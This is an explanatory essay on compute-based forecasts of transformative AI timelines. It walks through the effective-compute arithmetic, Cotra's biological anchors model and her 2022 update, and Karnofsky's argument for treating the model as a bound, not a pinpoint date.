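# Translating a compute-based model into an all-things-considered view of transformative AI timelines

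## What does a compute-based model calculate, and what is an all-things-considered view?

A compute-based model estimates when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some milestone by comparing the computation needed to train an AI that capable with the computation developers will be able to afford. The result is a timeline, which in this field means a probability distribution over dates. The people who build and use such models usually form their own estimate separately. This estimate, called the all-things-considered view, also accounts for whatever the model leaves out and the chance that the model is wrong.

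The milestone is usually transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), written on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines this as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky meant the term to be more inclusive than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything a person can). The definition is hard to apply because it concerns effects on the world, and Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) reports that most people who came across it misunderstood it.

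Matthew Barnett's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), written for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, defines the arrival of transformative AI as the first year after 2022 in which gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30%, or fewer than one billion biological humans remain alive. The last condition covers a catastrophe that comes without an economic boom.

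### Why computation, and how to count it

The method is older than the current kind of AI. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec started from the number of operations per second that a human brain performs and predicted human-level machines by 2010. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s, according to the history in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) shifted the comparison from the computing needed to run an AI to the computing needed to train one. Training is the long process of trial and error in which a system learns its abilities, and it takes enormous amounts of computing for the most advanced systems.

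Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Training GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

AI also needs data and clever design, but these models focus on computation, or "compute", partly because it is easier to measure. Compute has a unit, while data and algorithms have no standard one, as Epoch AI noted in a 2022 summary of Cotra's report. A more substantial reason, also given in that summary, is that researchers had proposed many of the successful designs decades earlier, but those designs became competitive only when enough compute was available to run them. Researchers have also found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the compute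 used in training and the resulting performance. This is decent evidence that past progress needed more compute, but weaker evidence that more compute will be enough.

Better algorithms enter the calculation as a multiplier. If a new training technique lets a developer reach the same level of ability with a third of the compute, a 10^25 FLOP run with the technique is equivalent to a 3 × 10^25 FLOP run without it. Researchers call this adjusted figure effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

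The compute requirement is the effective compute that the modeller assumes is enough for the milestone. It makes sense only relative to the algorithms of a stated year. Barnett's own best guess was about 10^32 FLOP "using 2023 algorithms". The same AI would take fewer actual operations with 2030 algorithms.

### The formula

Effective compute at the frontier is the product of three things:

effective compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

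Developers' spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency have each tended to grow by some factor every year, and multiplying those factors gives the growth in effective compute. As an example with invented numbers, if developers double their spending each year, hardware makers deliver 25% more FLOP per dollar, and researchers make algorithms 1.6 times as efficient, then effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.25 × 1.6 = 4 each year.

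The milestone date is the date at which this growing quantity meets the requirement. With steady growth, the wait is

years = (orders of magnitude still missing) / log10(yearly growth factor)

The denominator is the number of orders of magnitude gained each year. For growth of 4x a year, this is log10(4), or about 0.6. So if today's largest training run falls six orders of magnitude short of the requirement, the wait is 6 / 0.6, or about ten years.

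Because the forecast date depends on the logarithm of the compute requirement, getting the requirement wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only about five years if compute grows 4x a year. This is why modellers thought the exercise worth attempting even though nobody knows the requirement to within a factor of a thousand.

Steady growth is a simplification, and modellers adjust it to allow for both slower and faster progress. Spending cannot double forever, so Barnett's framework has it level off at some fraction of world output. In the invented example, suppose developers double their spending each year for five years and then hold it flat. Effective compute grows by three of the required six orders of magnitude in those five years. After that it only doubles each year, so the remaining three take another ten years, and the total wait rises from ten years to fifteen. Progress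 could also be faster, because AI that falls short of the milestone may still speed up the research that leads to it. Barnett illustrated the size of this effect with a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which reaches full automation around 2040 on its default settings and in 2053 with the effects of partial automation switched off.

The formula gives a single date if each input is a single number, and a probability distribution over dates if the inputs are uncertain. Suppose the compute requirement is uncertain, so that the gap is equally likely to be three, six or nine orders of magnitude. If compute grows 4x a year, closing the gap would take about 5, 10 or 15 years, each with a one-in-three probability.

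Growth is uncertain too, and it behaves differently. Here are the waits, in years, for three gaps and three growth rates:

| Orders of magnitude missing | Growth of 8x a year | Growth of 4x a year | Growth of 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| 9 | 10 | 15 | 30 |

In the middle row, the growth rate changes in equal steps (0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 orders of magnitude per year), but faster growth brings the date forward by three years while slower growth pushes it back by ten. Because the formula divides by the growth rate, errors in that rate stretch the late side of the distribution much more than the early side. If all nine cells are equally likely, the median wait is ten years, with the shortest about seven years below it and the longest twenty years above it.

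Real models do the same thing, but with a smooth range for each input instead of three values. The computer draws a random value for every input, works out the date, repeats this many times and tallies the results, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. Barnett's guess for the requirement had a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude, as he explained in a forum comment under *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. His guess of 10^32 FLOP is seven orders of magnitude above GPT-4's 10^25. At the illustrative growth rate of 4x a year, closing that gap takes about twelve years, and one standard deviation moves the answer by five years either way.

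### Median, mode and percentiles

A timeline is a probability distribution, so a single year quoted from it could be the median, another percentile or the mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. The 10th percentile is the date by which that chance is 10%, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is an 80% interval. The mode is the most likely year.

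The median and the mode are the same in a symmetrical bell curve, but timeline distributions are rarely symmetrical. The milestone cannot happen in the past, but it might take decades longer than expected or never happen. Probability is therefore concentrated in a few early years and declines slowly over many later ones. Less than half of it falls before the peak, so the median is later than the mode.

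The most likely year in a forecast can be much earlier than the median. In the distribution Barnett published in May 2023, the most likely single year for transformative AI was 2029, but the median was 2045, and he gave only an 18% chance of arrival before 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has a reputation for short timelines, but his distribution has the same shape. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026). For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

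Ord objects that no single number sums this up. A listener who hears "four years" will take it to mean something like three to five, when the forecaster also believes there is a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than 25. That seems right, and press coverage has since shown the problem. When the AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025, several newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, reported that the group's forecast had slipped. They had compared the mode of the old forecast with a different point on the new model's curve, and the group objected to this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for AGI had still moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

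The new model's date came from running the model once with every input set to its own median value, so it was not, strictly speaking, a median. This is a convenient way to get a single trajectory, but the result sometimes differs a good deal from the median of the full simulation.

### Four things that get confused

The first is the model's output, which is the distribution a model gives for a particular set of inputs. Two people can therefore run the same model with different inputs and get different dates. Newspapers made a mistake here too. They presented the dates from the new model's website as Kokotajlo's view, but the website opened with the parameter values of his colleague Eli Lifland.

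The output also covers less than people want to know. Cotra's model, for example, estimates when some AI project could afford the computation to train a transformative system, but not whether the project would succeed. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky pointed out that developers must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way for the system to practise the hardest tasks a huge number of times, which might be prohibitively difficult. He also listed omissions that could make transformative AI arrive sooner, such as a far more efficient training method that nobody has yet thought of.

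The forecaster's trust in the model is a separate judgement about how likely the model's structure is to be roughly right. It is easy to confuse with a judgement that the model is better than its rivals. Kokotajlo held both opinions in December 2025. He considered his group's model the best available on how AI might automate AI research, but said he did not trust it all that much on timelines, only more than any other single method. Lower trust moves the forecaster's overall probability further from the model's. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2035, and a forecaster thinks the model is 70% likely to be sound. If it is unsound, she would put the chance at 20%. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%.

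An independent impression is what a forecaster would believe from the arguments alone. It can draw on the model, other evidence, and other people's reasons as far as the forecaster knows them, but it gives no weight to the mere fact that those people hold their views. Forecasters have a practical reason to keep it separate. If everyone adjusts toward everyone else before speaking, a newcomer who hears ten people agree will count ten pieces of evidence when there may have been only two or three. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* said that, for this reason, the probabilities he gives are usually close to his view before deferring to others. He added that deferring makes his distribution a bit wider and its median later.

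The all-things-considered view is the forecaster's final distribution, and the one to act on, after taking into account the model, the other evidence, other people's opinions and the possibility of error.

The phrase "all-things-considered view" is used in two ways. In discussions of how much to defer to one's peers, it is contrasted with an independent impression. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression*, Gregory Lewis described this contrast as "credence by my lights" against "credence all things considered". People who build timeline models instead contrast it with the model's output. The AI Futures Project uses the phrase for its forecasts of what will happen in the world, including adjustments to what its models produce. A forecaster can make such adjustments without deferring to anybody, for example because she knows that the model ignores a shortage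 of data. Getting from a model's output to a final view can therefore involve two separate adjustments, one for the model's limitations and one for other people's views, and readers often can't tell from a published number how much each contributed.

A model's output can differ widely from an all-things-considered view even when both come from the same people. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, participants predicted several of the inputs to Cotra's model. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, feeding those predictions into the model gave earlier dates for transformative AI than the participants' own overall forecasts did. The inputs were their own, so disagreement over them cannot explain the difference. Either the participants doubted the way the model combines the inputs, or they knew something that the model leaves out, or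 their beliefs were inconsistent.

Those explanations look the same from outside, since in each case a person gives a later date than the model does. Only the first two would justify the later date. What justifies a forecaster in moving from a model's output to a different all-things-considered view, and how large a move does it justify?

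## How did Ajeya Cotra get from the biological anchors model to her own forecast?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the biological anchors model, which gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI. Her own median was about 2050. The two dates are close largely because she had already used her judgement in building the model. She chose its biological comparisons, decided how much to trust each one and slowed down a trend she thought was too fast. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her own median to about 2040. The biggest reason was that she had changed her mind about what a transformative AI would need to be able to do.

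The model starts by estimating how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Cotra had in mind an AI that would raise economic growth from roughly 3% a year to 30%. Nobody had trained anything close to that, so she had no direct measurement to extrapolate from. Instead, she used the one proven example of general intelligence, the human being, and estimated the computation that produced it in several ways, each called a "biological anchor". She turned each anchor into a probability distribution many orders of magnitude wide, then combined the distributions.

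### The six anchors

The anchor that requires the least compute is a human lifetime of learning. Cotra put the brain's computation at about 10^15 FLOP/s and assumed that a person needs about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft. But AI learns far less efficiently than a child. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Cotra therefore multiplied the lifetime figure by a thousand, a factor she described as somewhat arbitrary.

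The evolution anchor requires the most computation. Animals have had neurons for roughly 10^16 seconds, or several hundred million years. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time, and that the average one had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, performing about 10^4 FLOP/s. That makes 10^41 FLOP in total. She thought engineers could improve on natural selection, for instance with smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness, but she did not lower the estimate. She called this "an easy fudge" to make up for any of evolution's computation that the estimate might have missed.

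She put the most weight on three anchors that treat a transformative AI as a much larger version of the neural networks of 2020. Here she assumed a network that performs about 10^16 FLOP for each second of its experience, ten times her figure for the brain. It would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training cost is then

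training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points rises with the number of parameters, to the power of 0.8. Cotra based this mainly on experiments with much smaller language models. The seconds per data point are the "effective horizon length", roughly how long the AI has to act before anyone can tell whether it is doing well. (Later forecasters use the similar term "time horizon" for something else, the length of task that an AI can complete.)

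Cotra gives the example of training an AI to pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. Judging one attempt takes about an hour of play, or 3,600 seconds. A network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 billion parameters, might run on 10^11 FLOP per second of experience. Under Cotra's scaling rule, a network that size needs about 65 billion data points. Multiplying the seconds per attempt, the FLOP per second and the number of data points gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. She wasn't surprised that nobody had built such an AI, since one that learns video games quickly isn't worth that much.

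The horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty, and it could plausibly be anything from one second to several years. The case for a long horizon is that a transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Animals evolved that ability through selection over whole lifetimes, so training might need feedback over months or years too. The case for a short horizon is that a model may learn much of what it needs by predicting the next word, which provides feedback at every word, and that developers can break long tasks into short steps. Cotra allowed for both possibilities by splitting the range into three anchors, with typical horizons of 32 seconds, nine hours and one year.

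The last anchor, the genome, keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but replaces the number of parameters with the number of bytes in human DNA, about 7.5 × 10^8. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than through every possible brain. Cotra was sceptical because, if this anchor were right, the AI that learns video games would cost only two or three million dollars, and researchers who had tried to build such systems should have succeeded by 2020.

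| Anchor | Median requirement, in FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these (more than evolution) | – | 10% |

### Where the weights came from

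Cotra weighted the seven hypotheses in the table largely from the top down, rather than one by one. She began by estimating a 90% chance that the evolution anchor, or one requiring less computation, would be enough. Part of her reasoning was that AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons, even though its whole training run used, by her count, less computation than one second of evolutionary history. She could see someone defending a 25% chance that none of the anchors was enough, but not 50%.

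Cotra next estimated an 80% chance that the compute required for the long-horizon network, or less, would be enough. She then gave 35% to the three anchors requiring the least compute and 30% to the medium horizon, which she considered the most likely. The weights for the long horizon and evolution were what was left over. She called the long-horizon network the "naive default" view, and gave it only 15% because she thought less compute would probably be enough, not because she found the idea implausible.

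Before applying the weights, Cotra adjusted the distributions to account for the fact that no one had yet built a transformative AI. Some of them, especially the lifetime anchor's, gave a real chance that training one would take no more computation than developers had already used. She argued that if so little were enough, some company would have done it, or would at least be making a great deal of money from something close. She therefore set the probability to zero below 10^23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and reduced it by a shrinking amount between there and 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and very little of the rest.

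Given that correction, a forecaster who moves the model's curve later "because today's AI is nowhere near transformative" counts the same evidence twice, at least for AI as it stood in 2020.

To combine the anchors, Cotra multiplies each anchor's probability that a given amount of computation is enough by that anchor's weight, then adds up the results. At 3 × 10^34 FLOP, for example, the medium-horizon anchor contributes half of its 30% weight, or 15 percentage points, and the anchors that require less computation contribute most of theirs. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) points out that the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and its author doubted that the report's arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty about timelines by much.

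### From requirements to dates

Cotra used three more forecasts to turn this into a curve over years. In the first, on hardware, she estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and assumed that amount would double every two and a half years, a little faster than between 2010 and 2018 and a little slower than Moore's law.

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. After that, it could grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year.

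Cotra departed furthest from the data in her assumptions about algorithmic progress. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had found in 2020 that the computation needed to match a well-known image classifier had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra used halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She reasoned that the measured gains came from narrow tasks with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. They couldn't do that for transformative AI because they had no such system to test. She also thought that reducing the computation needed for transformative AI might require separate advances in, say, vision and language. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how much to adjust for these differences.

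A small change in the halving time compounds into a large change in the compute requirement. From 2020 to 2050, halving every three years cuts the requirement about a thousandfold, while halving every 16 months cuts it about six-million-fold. Yet Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that algorithms then improved much faster than she had assumed.

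A rough calculation shows how the parts fit together, using the inputs above, a US GDP of $21 trillion in 2020 and, for simplicity, a three-year halving time for every anchor.

| Year | FLOP the largest run could afford | Short-horizon median | Medium-horizon median | Long-horizon median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 9 × 10^27 | 10^30 | 3 × 10^33 | 10^37 |
| 2040 | 5 × 10^30 | 10^29 | 3 × 10^32 | 10^36 |
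| 2050 | 2 × 10^32 | 10^28 | 3 × 10^31 | 10^35 |
| 2060 | 4 × 10^33 | 10^27 | 3 × 10^30 | 10^34 |

The affordable amount of compute passes the short-horizon median in the mid-2030s, the medium-horizon median in the mid-2040s, and the long-horizon median shortly after 2060. Its growth slows in the early 2040s, when spending hits its ceiling.

For each year, Cotra's spreadsheet calculates how much of the combined distribution of compute requirements lies below the affordable amount, and uses that share as the probability of transformative AI by that year. The best-guess version gives about 8% by 2030 and 17% by 2036. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that it gives about 46% by 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, which summarizes the report and the dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejected its method, gives the median as 2052 and the probability by 2100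 as almost 80%. The probability cannot rise above 90% this century, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive before 2100 if none of the anchors was enough.

How much of this did anyone measure?

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Size of the human genome | Measured |
| Computation in the human brain | Judged, from rough counts of synapses and how often they fire |
| Size of a transformative AI relative to the brain | Judged |
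| Growth of data needs with network size | Measured on far smaller networks, then extrapolated |
| Horizon length | Judged |
| Weights of the anchors, including "none of these" | Judged |
| Price of computation | Past trend measured, future rate judged |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Measured on narrow tasks, then slowed by judgement |
| Spending on the largest run | Judged |

Most of the important inputs are matters of judgement. The only undisputed biological number, the size of the genome, affects an anchor with a weight of just 10%. Karnofsky found the method more informative than any other forecast of transformative AI, but thought its many assumptions and uncertain estimates made it less reliable.

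Cotra published an aggressive and a conservative version of the spreadsheet beside her best guess, along with a blank template for readers' own numbers. She gave 80% to the long-horizon network or something requiring less computation, but could see how someone might say one third. That change alone would move the median decades later, because the five anchors below evolution could never together bring the probability to 50%. It would reach 50% only after computation on the scale of evolution became feasible.

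### From the curve to Cotra's own probabilities

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) notes that the report has a section called "Translating into views on TAI timelines" because the curve estimates only when the training run becomes affordable. Cotra's own forecast was about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, compared with 17% and 2052 in the spreadsheet.

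So she ended up slightly below the curve in the early years and slightly above it later. This would make sense if she expected the first affordable training run to come some time before a successful one, and thought that researchers might, given enough decades, find a route that the anchors leave out. But the differences are so small that they could be due to rounding.

Cotra wrote in 2022 that these figures had been "roughly close to" her all-things-considered probabilities, and that other ways of thinking about timelines had given her little reason to move away from them. She added that her probabilities varied a good deal, and that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on a different day or if the question had been worded differently. An adjustment of two years is well within that variation.

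Cotra made most of her adjustments inside the model, and most of them pushed the date later. She lowered the probability that training would need very little compute, assumed slower algorithmic progress than the measured trend, and assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if every anchor's compute estimate proved too low. A forecaster who starts from raw anchors and measured trends would have to make those adjustments afterwards.

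This also means that the agreement between 2052 and 2050 adds little evidence for either date. The two numbers are not independent, because Cotra chose the weights, saw the resulting curve and then reported a view close to it. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that released the report, she said that she had focused on the structure of the framework and that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux". She asked readers not to circulate the report's key graphs on their own.

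### The 2022 update

By August 2022 Cotra had moved much further from the 2020 curve than she had ever been when she published it.

| Transformative AI by | Best-guess curve, 2020 | Cotra's view, 2020 | Cotra's view, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | – | 15% |
| 2036 | 17% | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | – | – | 50% |
| 2050 | 46% | 50% | 60% |

Cotra expressed part of the change as a likelihood ratio. Raising her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% raised the odds from about 0.18 to about 0.54, a factor of three. For that update to be right, what she had seen and thought about since 2020 must have been three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in a world where it doesn't. For 2050 the ratio is only 1.5. The new evidence mostly moved probability from the middle of the century into the next two decades, with a smaller effect on her forecast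 that transformative AI would arrive by 2050.

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance and did not assign a number of years to each. In the rough calculation above, effective compute grows about 450-fold between 2040 and 2050, so moving the median from 2050 to 2040 is like cutting the estimated compute requirement by a factor of about 450.

#### A changed picture of the milestone

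Her first reason was that she had lowered the bar for what an AI must do to be transformative. In 2020 she had pictured an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough. If human researchers were ten years from building an AI scientist, AI developers that sped up the field tenfold would cut that to one year. An AI that can do AI research is therefore almost as transformative as one that can do all of science, and it should be easier to build because it only has to master one field.

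This change affected the model's most uncertain input, the horizon length. Cotra had leaned toward longer horizons because she thought a transformative AI must learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. She had since seen little evidence that developers could train this ability without a lot of compute, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need it. Programming offers plenty of training data and quick feedback, so an AI trained on short tasks might speed up AI research a great deal, and that research could later produce systems that learn efficiently.

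One commenter on the post objected that this assumes human labour is what holds AI research back. Experiments also need computation, and many of the best recent results had come from applying huge amounts of it to fairly simple techniques. If so, automating the researchers would speed things up by less than Cotra supposed. The objection is serious because her argument needs a large speed-up, and an AI that only doubled the pace of research would still leave five of her ten years.

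#### Changed inputs

The simplest correction was to hardware. Cotra had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by three separate factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which multiply to a little over nine. Correcting this raises the starting point but doesn't change the growth rate. For dates around 2050, when spending in the model has reached its ceiling, the correction moves the forecast about four years earlier.

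She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that developers could build transformative AI with roughly the computation needed to scale a language model up to the size of a brain. That would take about 30 times less computation than her short-horizon anchor, the lowest of the 2020 neural network anchors, because a language model has a horizon of about one second and that anchor had a typical value of 32 seconds.

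Cotra also changed how she projected spending, hardware and algorithms. In 2020 she had extended the existing trends. She now expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in research, and AI to take over parts of that research before it became transformative. Both would make progress faster than the old trends. This changes the structure of the model, since each quantity now depends on the others.

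One input moved Cotra's forecast the other way, toward a later date. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, whereas Cotra had used the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. The study had found a more efficient way to train, so several commenters were puzzled that it made her date later. Cotra had fixed the size of the network by comparison with the brain, and a network of that size now needed more data and therefore more computation. Someone who fixes the level of performance instead finds that developers can reach it with less computation, and so moves the date earlier.

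#### Considerations outside the model

Deep learning had kept improving with scale for two more years, when, as Cotra noted, it could have stalled. This raised her confidence only modestly, because the 2020 model already included an 80% probability that the improvement would continue.

AI had also beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks. The biological anchors model could not account for this because it made almost no near-term predictions to check. For example, knowing that a network is about as large as a mouse's brain does not tell anyone how well it should write code. Cotra counted the surprise as a reason for shorter timelines but was unsure how much weight to give it. She also saw a reason for longer timelines, because she had expected companies to do more with language models by then, such as building assistants that write emails and do simple shopping. Their slow progress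 suggested that the models were less capable than they looked, or that turning capability into economic value was harder than she had believed.

She rejected some views that often go with short timelines. She did not expect someone to stumble on the core of intelligence and cause a sudden jump, and she thought there was only about a 15% chance that training the first transformative AI would cost less than $10 billion.

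Cotra also described pressures on her own judgement, and did not know how to correct for them. Having published a later date, she had an incentive to update slowly, since a large change would make her earlier view look less reasonable. Her social circle, however, encouraged shorter timelines. Most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that her timelines were too long and very little that they were too short, although most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have called them too short. She also noticed that she spent most of her time imagining worlds in which AI progressed quickly.

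The resulting distribution has an odd drop in 2040, from almost 4% a year between 2036 and 2040 to 1% a year between 2040 and 2050. A commenter pointed out that if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2040, this implies only a 20% chance of it arriving in the following decade. Cotra replied that some drop makes sense because spending was rising quickly from a low base, and developers could not keep increasing it at that pace once the largest runs cost tens of billions of dollars. The commenter agreed but said that nobody could know the slowdown would come right around 2040, and that uncertainty about its timing should smooth out the curve, which seems correct.

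A similar dip appears earlier. Cotra had mentioned a 10% chance by about 2026, which leaves only five percentage points for the four years to 2030 and 20 for the next six. When a reader suggested moving the 10% mark to 2027 or 2028, she agreed that 2026 looked a bit too early and said she was tempted to change it, but that such intuitions were likely to shift from day to day.

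## What is the difference between using a model to inform a timeline and letting it generate one?

A forecaster lets a model generate her timeline when she runs it on her best inputs and adopts the resulting distribution as her own. She lets it inform her timeline when she draws a narrower conclusion from it and uses her overall judgement to set the date. The distinction matters because an objection can rule out the first use without affecting the second. A model that ignores a shortage of training data will give the wrong date, but it may still correctly show that a slowdown in algorithms would delay AI more than a slowdown in spending.

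### What a model can supply besides a date

A forecaster can use a model to set a bound. If developers could afford even a very wasteful way of training transformative AI by 2060, she has reason to doubt much later dates, even though she expects them to use another method. A bound can be informative even when nobody will reach it. Suppose she knows only that the compute requirement lies within the 20 orders of magnitude above today's largest training run, and she spreads her probability evenly over them. Each order of magnitude gets 5%, so there is a 20% chance that the next four will be enough. If the upper limit were 40 orders of magnitude away, that chance would be 10%.

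A model also shows which input moves the date most. In the rough calculation above, the affordable amount of compute passes the medium-horizon anchor's median in about 2046. Cutting the requirement tenfold brings that forward by about four years, while replacing the three-year halving time for algorithms with the measured 16 months brings it forward by about eight. Even a forecaster who believes none of these dates learns that she should look into algorithmic progress before debating the compute requirement.

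A forecaster can use the model to estimate how far new data should move her timeline, even if she never believed the model's own date. Suppose her median is 2045 and the model's is 2052. She then learns that a dollar buys nine times as much computation as the model assumed, roughly the correction Cotra made to her hardware estimate in 2022. This moves the model's median about four years earlier, to 2048. The forecaster can move her own median by the same amount, to 2041, or by less if she doubts the model.

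Finally, two people can use a model to find out what they disagree about. Karnofsky knew several people who had drawn medians of 15 years or less from Cotra's analysis, while his own was about 40 years. Such people can compare their inputs one by one. Someone who thinks a lack of training data will block progress, however much compute there is, can raise the weight on "none of these anchors" from 10% to 25% and shrink the other weights in proportion. This lowers the probability of transformative AI by 2050 from 46% to about 38%. Both sides then know that they disagree about data, and that this disagreement changes the 2050 probability by about 8 percentage points.

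A model's structure can be worth publishing even when its numerical estimate isn't. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026), a post that attacks Cotra's method, recalled having to estimate in 2015 the size of the 2025 market for carbon fibre car parts. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The commenter persuaded the bosses that no single estimate would help anyone make a decision, said so in the introduction, and gave readers a flowchart of how the market might develop and how they could respond.

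### Karnofsky's case for bounds

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he had heard of the model. He grants that it "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute force, through an enormous amount of trial and error on very hard tasks, and says they almost certainly won't. He expected a messier process, with no single giant training run. Narrow AI systems would prove useful and attract money, companies would collect data on how people use them, researchers would improve the designs, and eventually some combination of systems would automate enough of science to be transformative. He also grants that the model treats compute as the only major obstacle, which it probably isn't.

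He contrasts this with climate modelling. Climate modellers try to include every major influence on temperature, so their central estimate is a best guess. Cotra's model leaves out easily identified factors that are almost certain to matter, so its median is not a best guess in the same sense.

Karnofsky concludes from the model that compute will become extremely plentiful. Under its projections, developers in 2060 could afford to train a network ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take a huge amount of computation to attempt even once. They would also have had 40 years to work on everything else, about as long as from the Apple IIe to his essay. He used this to form judgements about three dates.

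| Transformative AI by | His probability | Range he could sympathise with | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | Enough compute on some anchors, but several uncertain things must go right |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Enough compute for enormous runs, and 40 years to solve other problems |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% | Computation on the scale of evolution, and 80 years to find new approaches |

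These are bounds on reasonable opinion more than on the date. He puts half of his probability after 2060, whereas an ordinary upper bound would have nearly all of it before. The model helps him rule out extreme views. Someone who gives transformative AI less than a 25% chance by 2060 has to explain why it would probably still not exist when compute is abundant and researchers have had four decades to work on the other obstacles.

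Karnofsky arrived at his 50% by judgment rather than taking it from the spreadsheet. He started from the feeling that he would be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate that into 60% to 65%, but he lowered it here because he thought people who predict transformative AI bear a significant burden of proof.

### What has to be true for the bound to hold

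Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that training one enormous model is an unusually crude way to get transformative AI. The date when developers can afford to train such a model is therefore a "soft upper bound" on when they get transformative AI by any method. The bound is soft because several things could still go wrong.

Cotra's forecast depends on computation getting cheaper, which she assumed would continue for about six orders of magnitude before levelling off. A calculation posted with *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* suggests that the rising cost of chip factories could slow this. If that cost keeps growing at its past rate, the world will be spending its entire output on chip factories by about 2080. To keep the factories' share of the economy steady, growth in their cost would have to slow about sixfold. If past hardware gains came from ever more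 expensive factories, computation per dollar would then double only every 20 years or so.

If that slowdown began in 2020, the extreme case, the largest affordable run in 2060 drops from 4 × 10^33 FLOP to about 3 × 10^29 in the rough calculation above. This is still well above the short-horizon anchor's median for 2060, but about ten times too small for the medium-horizon anchor. Developers would be "swimming in compute", as Karnofsky puts it, only if the short-horizon view is right.

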